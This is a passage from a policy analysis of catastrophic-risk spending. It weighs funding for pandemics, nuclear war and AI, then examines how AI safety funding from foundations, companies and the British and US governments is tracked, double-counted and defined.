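The size of the cut in risk is the weakest part of the argument. To defend it, they asked readers to imagine many possible worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, and a cut of 0.01 points would be worth only $65 billion. On the less cautious assumptions, the package would still pay for itself twice over if the true cut were a tenth of what they expected.

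Their calculation also doesn't show how to divide the money. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemised is for biological threats, with up to $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI. More than half of the total comes from doubling the White House's $88.2 billion pandemic request of 2022 to cover ten years. If the AI research produced nearly all of the 0.1-point cut, the package would pass the test even though most of the money achieved very little.

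A separate argument for the pandemic measures is based on the cost of COVID-19, which one estimate puts at $16 trillion for the United States. At that cost, cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, and the biological measures would cost about $30 billion a year. A pandemic this bad happens about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five to achieve that cut. This argument is more convincing than the one about 5 billion deaths because it relies on something that has happened. But the benefit only slightly exceeds the cost, and a cut of 0.1 points wouldn't be enough to justify the spending.

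### Why the order can change

Shulman and Thornley answered doubts about their probabilities by pointing out that the risks often only need to exceed some low value. That is a good answer when a government is deciding whether to spend anything, but it helps much less in choosing between AI and pandemics when either risk could be several times larger than the other. Surveys of experts don't resolve which is larger, since machine learning researchers in one survey gave very different answers when the wording changed slightly.

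One catastrophe can also make another more likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a major war each year, and war raises that year's chance of a severe pandemic from 1% to 11%. Diplomacy that halves the chance of war also cuts the yearly chance of a pandemic by 0.05 percentage points. If a pandemic costs $20 trillion, this side effect is worth $10 billion a year, but a ranking that treats the risks separately would leave it out. Willis and colleagues think AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, which would complicate a ranking in the same way.

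The value of one measure depends on which others the government already has. Shulman and Thornley gave an invented example in which an engineered germ has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The combined risk is therefore 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and the water-testing network would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever is added second would remove only 0.25. The second may still be worth buying as a backup, but a list that credited each measure with 0.5 points would overstate their combined effect by a third.

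Some disagreements are about values, and better evidence wouldn't resolve them. Ord put the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%, and the chance of one from AI at 10%. Given these estimates, someone who cares mainly about people alive today might see AI as about twice as great a danger as nuclear war, while someone who cares mainly about all the people who could live in the future might see it as a hundred times as great.

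Shulman and Thornley wanted governments to base policy on what citizens are willing to pay, because voters wouldn't accept huge sacrifices for the distant future. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion for shelters from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. They thought this approach and one that gives great weight to future lives would support many of the same projects at first, since governments spend so little on prevention. But they accepted that, with a fixed budget, the second approach would probably shift some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics.

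### Spending without a single ranking

A government could fund a minimum capability for every serious hazard before deciding how to divide the rest of the money. The minimum might be an official in charge, a monitoring system, a plan and a few researchers. At $20 million a year per hazard, covering RAND's six hazards would cost $120 million a year, a modest sum for having some expertise in each if a ranking turned out to be wrong. Covering the 95 risks in the British register would cost $1.9 billion a year. Departments would lobby to add their own risks, so someone would have to limit the list.

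Governments can also pay first for capabilities that help in many emergencies. The British government prepares for consequences that different disasters share, such as injuries and power cuts, and keeps stockpiles and expert teams that it can use whatever the cause. Suppose backup power for hospitals costs $1 billion a year and is worth $0.5 billion against solar storms, $0.4 billion against cyberattacks and $0.3 billion against floods. Officials who considered each hazard separately would reject it, even though its total value of $1.2 billion exceeds its cost.

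Shared capabilities mostly help once a disaster has begun. A generator, for example, does nothing to prevent a nuclear war. Willis and colleagues thought possible AI disasters were too uncertain for them to list any response or recovery measures. A government that funded only shared capabilities would probably spend too little on prevention.

Willis and colleagues recommended more research to reduce the uncertainty, and such research can be worth much more than it costs. Suppose the $1 billion pandemic programme is certainly worth $2 billion a year, while the solar-storm programme is equally likely to be worth $0.04 billion, $0.4 billion or $4 billion a year. The solar-storm programme is worth about $1.5 billion on average, so a government that had to choose without more research should fund the pandemic programme. If a study first revealed the true figure, the government could fund the solar-storm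 programme in the one case in three where it is worth $4 billion, and the pandemic programme otherwise. The average benefit would rise from $2 billion to about $2.7 billion a year, so the study is worth up to $0.7 billion a year. Real studies are less conclusive, but most cost far less than $0.7 billion.

Research may not narrow the range of risk estimates much for nuclear war or AI, because the danger depends on decisions that people haven't made yet. In that case, officials could test each programme against all the plausible estimates, fund the programmes that pass under nearly all of them, and leave ministers to debate the rest.

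## How AI safety funding is tracked

No government seems to publish a figure for total spending on AI safety, which a minister would want to know before giving it more money. The most detailed public count comes from Manifund, a small non-profit that runs a website where donors fund AI safety projects. Its staff collect what foundations disclose, estimate the rest, and revise the results as they find mistakes. They mostly leave out spending by governments and AI companies.

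AI safety means work to stop AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. The field was tiny until recently. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated total spending at about $9 million a year, and Toby Ord put the 2020 figure at between $10 million and $50 million.

### What foundations give

On 1 November 2026, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) listed thirteen funders, with what each gave in 2025 and what Manifund expected it to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The two totals are not directly comparable because the 2026 figure is a forecast.

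Most of the 2025 money can be checked grant by grant. Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, accounts for $409 million of it. Manifund got this figure by adding up the grants on Coefficient's public lists for two funds. One list has 189 grants for advanced AI, worth $324.3 million. The other has 43 grants for global catastrophic risks in general, worth $85 million, so some may have little to do with AI.

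Even these lists keep changing. Over two weeks, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants. Some grants are also missing from them. Coefficient has said it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and training people for the field, more than its public list shows for the whole AI fund.

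For 2026, Manifund had to rely much more on what funders said they would do. These are its five largest figures:

| Funder | Figure for 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | A plan covering all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | An estimate, as the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | A target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed |
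| Macroscopic | $100 million | An upper limit for all its causes, which include animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | A job advert giving the amount it planned to "mobilize" |

Together, these figures make up 89% of the 2026 total. At least two of them, Coefficient's and Macroscopic's, seem to include money for other causes. The Astralis figure may describe money raised from donors more than money given to researchers, since the same advert stated a goal of making $100 million in grants in 2027.

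Ten months into the year, Coefficient's public lists showed $287 million for 2026. Manifund knew of three large grants that weren't on them: $160 million to the AI safety organisation Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. These bring the known total to about $527 million, roughly half the planned amount. Coefficient may have made other grants it hasn't listed, or it may be behind schedule.

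Giving by the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to measure. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", a category that includes protection against biological and cyber attacks. By November it had not published a list of these grants. Across all its programmes, it had announced commitments of $815 million, approved agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, and an outsider could cite any of these figures as its giving.

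Published plans can also underestimate funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63.1 million, partly because Moskovitz joined as a second funder.

### Doubling half a year

Estimates for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, have changed the most. In the summer of 2026 the bulletin's figure for Longview was $350 million, which its compiler had worked out from a running total on Longview's website:

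1. The total given to reduce AI risk stood at $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026.
2. The difference is $177 million.
3. Doubling that gives $354 million for a full year.

Doubling the first-half total gives a good estimate for the year only if the second half is similar. One very large gift in the spring would make the estimate too high, while donors who wait until December would make it too low. Longview might also have widened its definition of AI risk or started counting unpaid pledges.

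The website may have been out of date. If $89 million was the total at the end of 2024, the $177 million increase covers eighteen months. Longview directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Subtracting $60 million from the increase leaves $117 million for the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $234 million.

That is fairly close to the $200 million in the current bulletin. The old estimate fits the target poorly, because if Longview had already moved $177 million by June, it would have planned to move only $23 million in the rest of the year. Nobody outside Longview can be certain which explanation is right.

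Projecting a fund's annual giving from its average rate so far can understate the total if the fund is growing. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making grants at scale in 2026 and had given about $9.1 million that year by 1 November. Manifund used the average rate to project $11 million for the full year. But BlueDot had given $1.18 million in the previous seventeen days, and at that pace it would finish the year at more than $13 million.

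### Money that passes through several hands

Many AI safety donors give to a *regrantor*, a person or organisation that chooses projects and passes the money on. This makes it easy to count the same money twice.

Suppose a funder gives $10 million to a regrantor, which gives $8 million to researchers and spends $2 million on its own staff. A table that lists both as funders would total $18 million. The amount donors gave ($10 million) and the amount researchers received ($8 million) can each be useful, but the $18 million total measures neither, because it counts the regranted $8 million twice.

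A compiler can avoid double counting by subtracting every payment from one listed funder to another, which requires knowing what payments were made and when. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million to cover three years. The grant counts as 2025 spending for Coefficient, but BlueDot may pass some of it on in 2026 or 2027, so checking for duplicates within a single year would miss the overlap.

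The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, an older source of small grants, produced another overlap. The fund is giving about $2 million through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors fund projects together. Manifund includes that money in the $45 million it lists for Lightcone Commons, and apparently also in the $4 million it lists for the old fund and its successor.

Manifund warns that some money may be counted twice but thinks this doesn't change the overall picture. That is probably right for the smaller intermediaries. If every dollar given by Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the old fund's successor also appeared in another row, removing the duplicates would cut the 2026 total by $68 million, or 4%. Double counting of Longview's grants could matter more, because Longview mostly recommends grants that others fund.

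A regrant can also have effects out of proportion to its size. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four people directed $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group, as its first funding in August 2023. Timaeus grew and then merged with Resolution, which later received $160 million from Coefficient. The first grant was less than a thousandth the size of the second and would hardly show in an account of AI safety spending.

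Manifund uses the story to raise money for more regranting, and argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value. They can if they are large enough to outweigh all the failures. But Timaeus might have found another early donor, and Resolution might have won its grant without the merger. A fair test would compare all the groups that regrantors funded with similar groups they turned down.

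Manifund also runs a database called Trace, which lists individual grants back to 2007. It contained $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at its launch in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by November. Much of the increase must come from older grants that Manifund had newly found or estimated, because donors can't have given all of the extra $700 million in under three months. The sources include foundations' websites, American tax filings, disclosures by recipients and the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund warns that most of the cause labels come from AI and may be wrong, and that its figures for funders that don't report are best guesses.

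These figures can involve a lot of guesswork. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has multiple donors, Trace gives a 2026 figure of $25 million, while the bulletin gives $40 million, based on private communications. Trace has individual grants for only 9% of the money it attributes to this fund. Even an organisation's own grant records can be incomplete. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, but its payout chart shows 823 worth $35.5 million.

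Coefficient and its main donors also buy shares in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, they give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial interest in firms their policy work could affect. A compiler could reasonably count the investment as AI safety and the gift as malaria prevention, but a total that included both would count one payment twice.

### What companies disclose

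The leading AI developers employ their own safety researchers and give them computing power, and may well spend more on this than many of the foundations do. None seems to publish a yearly total, so outsiders estimate it from the number of staff.

The usual way to estimate a company's spending on AI safety is to multiply its number of safety researchers by their average pay, then double the result to cover offices, taxes and computing. A hypothetical company with 50 researchers earning $400,000 each would therefore spend $40 million a year. An estimate made this way in about 2023 put the combined spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller company, at $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The companies have grown greatly since then, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest.

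Doubling salaries to estimate total spending is especially doubtful for AI companies, because safety experiments can use a lot of computing power. If the invented company's researchers used $60 million of computing power, that and their $20 million in salaries would alone cost $80 million, twice the $40 million estimate. Staff numbers are also uncertain, because an engineer who builds a filter against requests for weapons advice may work in a product team, while a member of the safety team may spend half the week making the next model more useful.

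Companies announce the money they give to outsiders. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million. The fund gave out most of its money in 2024 and 2025 and, according to Manifund, seems to be winding down. In September 2026 Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, committed $5 million. In October Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years.

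Gifts of computing power are usually hard to compare with money. If a company charges $10 for computing power that costs it $4 to supply, a gift worth $250 million at full price would cost the company $100 million, or less if researchers didn't use it all. The gift would be worth $250 million to the researchers only if they would otherwise have bought that much at full price.

Some projects combine money from government, foundations and companies. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. Its backers include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. They haven't published how much each gave. If a tracker counts the whole fund as government money and also counts contributions reported by the backers, it will count those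 contributions twice.

### What governments pay their AI institutes

The clearest government figures come from Britain, where the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. DSIT (2025), the British science department, gave AISI's budget as £66 million for 2025/26. It planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million over those four years, to maintain the institute's existing work. DSIT warned that its plans were a guide and that actual spending might differ.

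A year later, the government changed its mind and announced another £120 million for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying over how many years. Spread over the three years from 2027/28, the money would raise AISI's yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. Spread over two years, it would raise the budget to £120 million. The announcement does give a period for a smaller item, £23 million over three years for an institute that studies the economics of AI.

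The figures may also become harder to follow. Computer Weekly reported that AISI was moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while the main research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), was moving to a new business and science department. Next year's AISI budget may therefore appear in a different department's documents, next to different programmes, even if the institute itself does not change.

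The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in the House would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI would eventually need about $100 million, and proposed an amendment to provide it. He withdrew the amendment because nobody could say exactly what CAISI would need.

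Funding for fiscal 2027 was also unsettled. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, but the gap may be wider. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £60 million is $78 million, nearly eight times CAISI's $10 million. Transformer may have used figures for a different year or compared pounds with dollars without converting them.

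Both budgets are small beside the largest private grants. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution would fund CAISI for sixteen years. CAISI's budget is also a poor measure of what the public gets from it. A spending account would show $10 million for the year even though, Transformer reported, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models in June 2026.

The European Union's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the most capable models, is harder to compare with either institute. It is part of the European Commission's digital department and also does many other jobs, such as promoting the use of AI, so its total budget would overstate what the EU spends on safety.

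### Why the larger government totals measure something else

Figures for government AI spending are much larger, but they mostly cover buying and developing AI. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a Brookings Institution analysis, identified 1,743 new US federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. The government had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts and could spend up to $91.8 billion.

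The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the contracts' potential value. A contract for software that finds targets in drone footage would count in full if its description mentioned AI. CAISI staff salaries and university research grants wouldn't count because they aren't contracts. A contract to test a model for dangerous behaviour would count, but it would look the same as the drone software in the total.

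The $91.8 billion is also a ceiling, and the government had committed only 8% of it. Commitments rose almost elevenfold between the second and third of the researchers' three collections of contracts, from $675 million to $7.2 billion, but the second collection covers about twenty months and the third about thirty. Per year, commitments rose about sevenfold, from roughly $405 million to $2.9 billion. That is still very fast growth, but we can infer almost nothing about safety from it.

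The US government also has a budget crosscut for computing research, known as NITRD after the programme that coordinates the work. The crosscut has a category for AI but none for AI safety, so research to make image recognition faster can be counted together with research to stop a model from deceiving its users.

Congress has requested many separate reports on AI. According to Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026), Congress used the fiscal 2026 spending laws to tell the Treasury to explain how it uses AI to enforce sanctions, and the Small Business Administration to list its AI and other computing projects. It also asked the Pentagon for quarterly progress reports on technologies, including AI, that it is developing with Britain and Australia. Congress could learn a fair amount from these reports about how agencies use AI, but none of them would provide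 a total for AI safety spending.

British legislators have had similar trouble. In 2023 Matt Hancock, a former health secretary, asked how much all departments planned to spend in the coming year on AI and four other critical technologies. The figure reported in PublicTechnology's *Government has spent £2.5bn on AI in past decade* (2023) covers the previous ten years and AI systems of every kind, so it doesn't show planned spending or how much of that was for safety.

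### Where safety ends and capability begins

Even with complete records, someone would have to decide which work counts as safety, because much safety work also makes AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known example. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method partly to make AI do what people want. Companies then used it to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

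Other kinds of safety work have the same double effect. Testers who measure how well a model can break into computers warn the public, but developers can use the same test to improve the model's hacking skills. Security measures on a company's computers can keep a dangerous model away from criminals and also protect trade secrets. A more reliable model makes fewer harmful mistakes and attracts more customers.

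An account of AI safety spending could count all work whose stated purpose is safety, or only work that would not have been funded without a concern for safety. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on making its model more reliable, and would have spent $90 million of that anyway to please customers. The account would show $100 million under the first rule and $10 million under the second. The second figure is more useful to a government deciding whether companies will protect the public without being forced to. But it depends on how much the company would have spent anyway, which an auditor can't check and the company has a reason to understate.

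Safety work can increase total harm. Suppose a model causes one serious failure in every million uses, and people use it 100 million times a year, causing 100 failures. Researchers then halve the failure rate. If people trust the model more as a result and use it 300 million times a year, it causes 150 failures. But if use would have tripled anyway, the research prevented 150 failures. Whether to count the work as protection therefore depends partly on why use increased.

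Some classifications are still reasonable despite these difficulties. A project to detect whether a model is hiding its intentions is much closer to safety than a project to make it answer faster, even if the first has some commercial value. Manifund sensibly counted only the $10 million that Schmidt Sciences had announced for AI safety research, because the foundation's wider AI programme is more about using AI for good and speeding up AI development.

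When a project serves both safety and other goals, a percentage of its cost could be counted as safety spending, as officials do for laboratories in biodefense. But there are few obvious ways to choose that percentage for AI. A public health laboratory can count how many of its tests are for anthrax, whereas work that makes a model follow instructions better usually improves both its safety and its usefulness. Publishing a narrow total and a broad one would be more honest than choosing an arbitrary share such as 50%.

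### One government under two definitions

Britain has published enough figures to try this. In the table below, the narrow definition covers work on dangers from AI systems themselves. The broad definition adds work that uses AI to protect the country from other threats, and work that protects it from threats AI could make worse. A dash means the definition excludes that programme, and a blank cell means nobody seems to have published the amount.

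| Programme | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, planned budget for 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m | £240m |
| AISI, extra money announced in autumn 2026 | £120m | £120m |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | £40m |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | – | £165m |
| Centre for finding cyber weaknesses (NERV) | – | £70m |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | – | £60m |
| Safety research funded by UKRI | | |
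| Safety work by defence and intelligence agencies | | |
| **Known total** | **£400m** | **£695m** |

The first row comes from DSIT and the others mostly from the Treasury. The £40 million figure, for a unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as using a computer.

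The known totals are probably too low because some cells are blank. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, UKRI will spend £1.6 billion directly on AI over four years, with more AI money spread through the rest of its budget. If 5% of the £1.6 billion went to safety, both columns would rise by £80 million. Someone who wanted a large figure could count the full £1.6 billion as safety spending and report £2.3 billion, nearly six times the narrow total, using only money the government has announced.

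The totals can't be reliably converted into yearly amounts. AISI's planned budget covers four years, but the Treasury's announcement doesn't give a period for most of the other items. Some of the money might also be spent after 2029/30.

The British technology industry's trade association, techUK, has already used a broad definition. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) grouped £415 million of the Budget under "AI security". The total covers the extra AISI money, the biosecurity initiative, the cyber weaknesses centre and the cyber shield. It leaves out the agentic unit, which investigates AI agents that go out of control, although that work is closer to AI safety than most of what is included. Only £120 million of the total, or 29%, meets the narrow definition.

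The biosecurity initiative is the hardest item to classify. Of its £165 million, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. A biodefense official would include all of it in a biodefense account. If Britain kept separate accounts for AI and biodefense, adding them together would count the £165 million, almost a quarter of the broad AI total, twice. A single account for all catastrophic risks would avoid this double counting, as it would for hospital budgets.

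OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, compared with the government's own £100 million. Counting the credits as public spending could triple the laboratory's apparent budget, but omitting them would hide how much it depends on two companies whose models another part of the government tests.

### What an official account would add

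US law requires a count of biodefense spending, a strategy's goals define what counts as biodefense, and departments must supply the figures. AI safety has no equivalent in the United States, so Manifund's compilers rely on web pages, job adverts and private messages, and can't require anyone to respond.

Trackers of AI safety funding explain their work better than OMB explained its biodefense total. Manifund gives notes for nearly all its main figures, says which are guesses, and records when a funder has changed or deleted a page. An official account could combine OMB's access to departments with notes like these.

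A spending account would be most useful for money that governments have announced but not yet explained. For AISI's extra £120 million, an entry could give the amount for each year, the department responsible, and whether Parliament had approved it. Later editions could add what AISI spent. Officials would also have to say how much of the announced money was new. techUK welcomed new money for AI security but noted that the same Budget had repackaged existing money for quantum technology.

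Announced funding can also change within weeks. Before the Budget, HM Treasury announced £60 million for a scheme to buy research from British AI companies. Afterwards, techUK listed £80 million for what appears to be the same scheme. The government may have added £20 million, or techUK's figure may include something else. With a single official list with dated corrections, readers could check which explanation is right.

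The scheme would also test the definitions, because it covers health and care as well as AI security, assurance and safe adoption. Officials would need to know which contracts it had paid for before they could count any of its spending as safety. They could classify each contract when they signed it. This would be much harder years later, when the staff who understood the contracts had moved on and departments had reason to relabel old work as safety.

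Payments between funders need their own column so that the same money is not counted twice. If AISI gave a university £5 million for a project and UKRI gave the same project £3 million, the account should show £8 million for the project and name both funders. If UKRI had instead given its £3 million to AISI to pass on as part of the £5 million, the account should show £5 million. Companies' gifts of computing power could go in a separate column, along with the price used to value them.

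A government can order its own departments to report all this, but it would usually need a law to get the same information from companies. It could ask the largest developers how many people work mainly on safety and what share of computing power those people use. Companies would be tempted to relabel other work as safety if they expected praise for high figures, but the figures would still be better than estimates from job titles, especially if an auditor could check them.

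Spending on defence and intelligence work is another gap that only the government could fill. Officials could publish one total for all the secret programmes, as the United States does for intelligence, and show the details to a few legislators. Without that total, a reader of the British table can't tell whether the defence and intelligence agencies spend £5 million or £500 million on AI safety.

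Government spending on AI safety should be easier to count now than biodefense spending was in 2023. The narrow list of British AI safety spending has only three known entries, while American biodefense spending was spread across sixteen departments and agencies when OMB published a total. A few officials could probably produce a rough first account in several weeks if they left uncertain figures blank.
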